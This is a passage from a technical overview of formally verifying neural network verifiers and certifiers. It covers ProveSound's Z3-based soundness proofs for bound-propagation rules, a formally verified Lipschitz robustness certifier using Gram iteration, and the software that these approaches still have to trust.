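ProveSound then has to show that if the condition holds for a neuron's inputs, it also holds for the neuron's output. It can't test every possible network, so it builds a small symbolic one whose values, limits and coefficients are variables. For a ReLU, this network starts with one input neuron and one output neuron. If the rule also refers to neurons in earlier layers, ProveSound adds those, without assuming anything about how they are connected. Any matching part of a real network is then a special case of the symbolic network.

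Finally, Z3, a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, searches for numbers that satisfy all the assumptions but violate the conclusion. If none exist, the rule is sound. For example, suppose a programmer forgot the constant term in the upper line of an unstable ReLU and wrote uz/(u − l). The values l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1 refute this rule, because the line gives 0.5, which is below the neuron's output of 1.

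ProveSound can also prove a family of rules at once. In one specification, the lower line of an unstable ReLU is (1 + s)z/2, where s can be any number from −1 to 1. A proof of this rule covers every slope from 0 to 1, the range that α-CROWN uses.

Backward passes are harder to verify because the number of steps depends on the network. The developer must supply a statement that stays true after every step, such as that the current expression never exceeds the neuron's value. ProveSound checks this statement and then uses it in the proof.

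The tests of ProveSound covered interval arithmetic, DeepPoly and CROWN, DeepZ, RefineZono, Vegas and Hybrid Zonotope. ProveSound proved the DeepPoly rule for ReLU in 1.5 seconds, for max pooling in 197 seconds and for a fully connected layer in 890 seconds. These proofs apply to networks with any number of layers, but only up to a maximum layer size, which in the main tests was 2,048 neurons for fully connected and convolutional layers and 10 inputs for pooling. The tests left out sigmoid and tanh, for which checking soundness may be undecidable, and ProveSound doesn't yet handle inequalities that link several neurons.

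Singh and colleagues also inserted random errors into the rules. ProveSound found the errors in ReLU rules in less than half a second, while some errors in pooling rules took up to half an hour to find. This shows that it can detect unsound rules, but the errors were artificial, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often published rules are wrong.

ProveSound checks the description of a rule, not the code a verifier runs. It proved DeepPoly's rule for average pooling in 0.36 seconds, but it would not have caught the average-pooling error in auto_LiRPA, where the code mishandled overlapping windows.

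### Formally verified certifiers

At CAV 2025, Tobler and colleagues presented a robustness certifier whose implementation they had formally verified. Verifying it was feasible because the method is simple. Like Murray's certifier, described earlier, it compares the margin at an image with Kε, where K is a Lipschitz constant.

Computing K requires the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Programs can only approximate this norm, and an underestimate could produce false certificates. Power iteration, a common method, approaches the norm from below. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above.

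For example, the 2 × 2 matrix W with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has spectral norm 2. The square root of the sum of its squared entries is √5, or about 2.24, which is a valid upper bound. Multiplying W by its transpose squares the diagonal entries to 4 and 1. The same calculation then gives √17, and taking the square root to undo the squaring gives about 2.03. One more round gives about 2.001.

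The certifier doesn't branch and handles only robustness, so it leaves some true properties unproved. Murray's own certifier also accounts for rounding in the deployed network, but the program that runs is a Python implementation without a formal proof. The theorem prover Rocq checked only the theory behind the certifier, with some standard facts about spectral norms taken as axioms. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with AI tools, then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, since Rocq checks the steps in between.

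General verifiers with this level of assurance are still very limited. Rocq-NN-Roll, presented at CAV in 2026, is a verifier written and proved correct in Rocq, but according to Isac and colleagues it scales only to networks with a few neurons.

### What still has to be trusted

Every approach relies on some software that it doesn't check. Carcara checks a certificate against a list of formulas that PICID writes after reading and preprocessing the network. If the parser misread a weight, or preprocessing changed the problem, the certificate could be valid for the wrong network. ProveSound relies on Z3 and on the verifier's code matching the ConstraintFlow description. A theorem about a certifier applies only to the numbers the certifier receives.

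The property also has to be encoded correctly. PICID can't yet handle conditions joined by "or", so Isac and colleagues split each digit query into nine, one for each wrong label. Carcara checks each certificate separately, so users have to trust that none of the nine is missing.

Carcara, the Imandra checker, and the certifier by Tobler and colleagues use exact arithmetic to avoid rounding errors. ProveSound's proofs are also about real numbers, but verifiers that use the rules it proves usually round their results, and ProveSound doesn't check this rounding. Of the methods in this section, only Murray's certifier covers the deployed network's own rounding.

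The network is usually one part of a larger program. Komendantskaya gives the example of a car whose neural network controls acceleration to keep a safe distance from the car in front. The network works with numbers scaled to lie between −1 and 1, while the safety requirement is about real distances and speeds. A complete argument needs a proof that the network has some property, a proof that the scaling preserves the property's meaning, and a proof that a controller with this property prevents a collision. The Vehicle language can already pass the first task to Marabou and the last to Agda, a general theorem prover.
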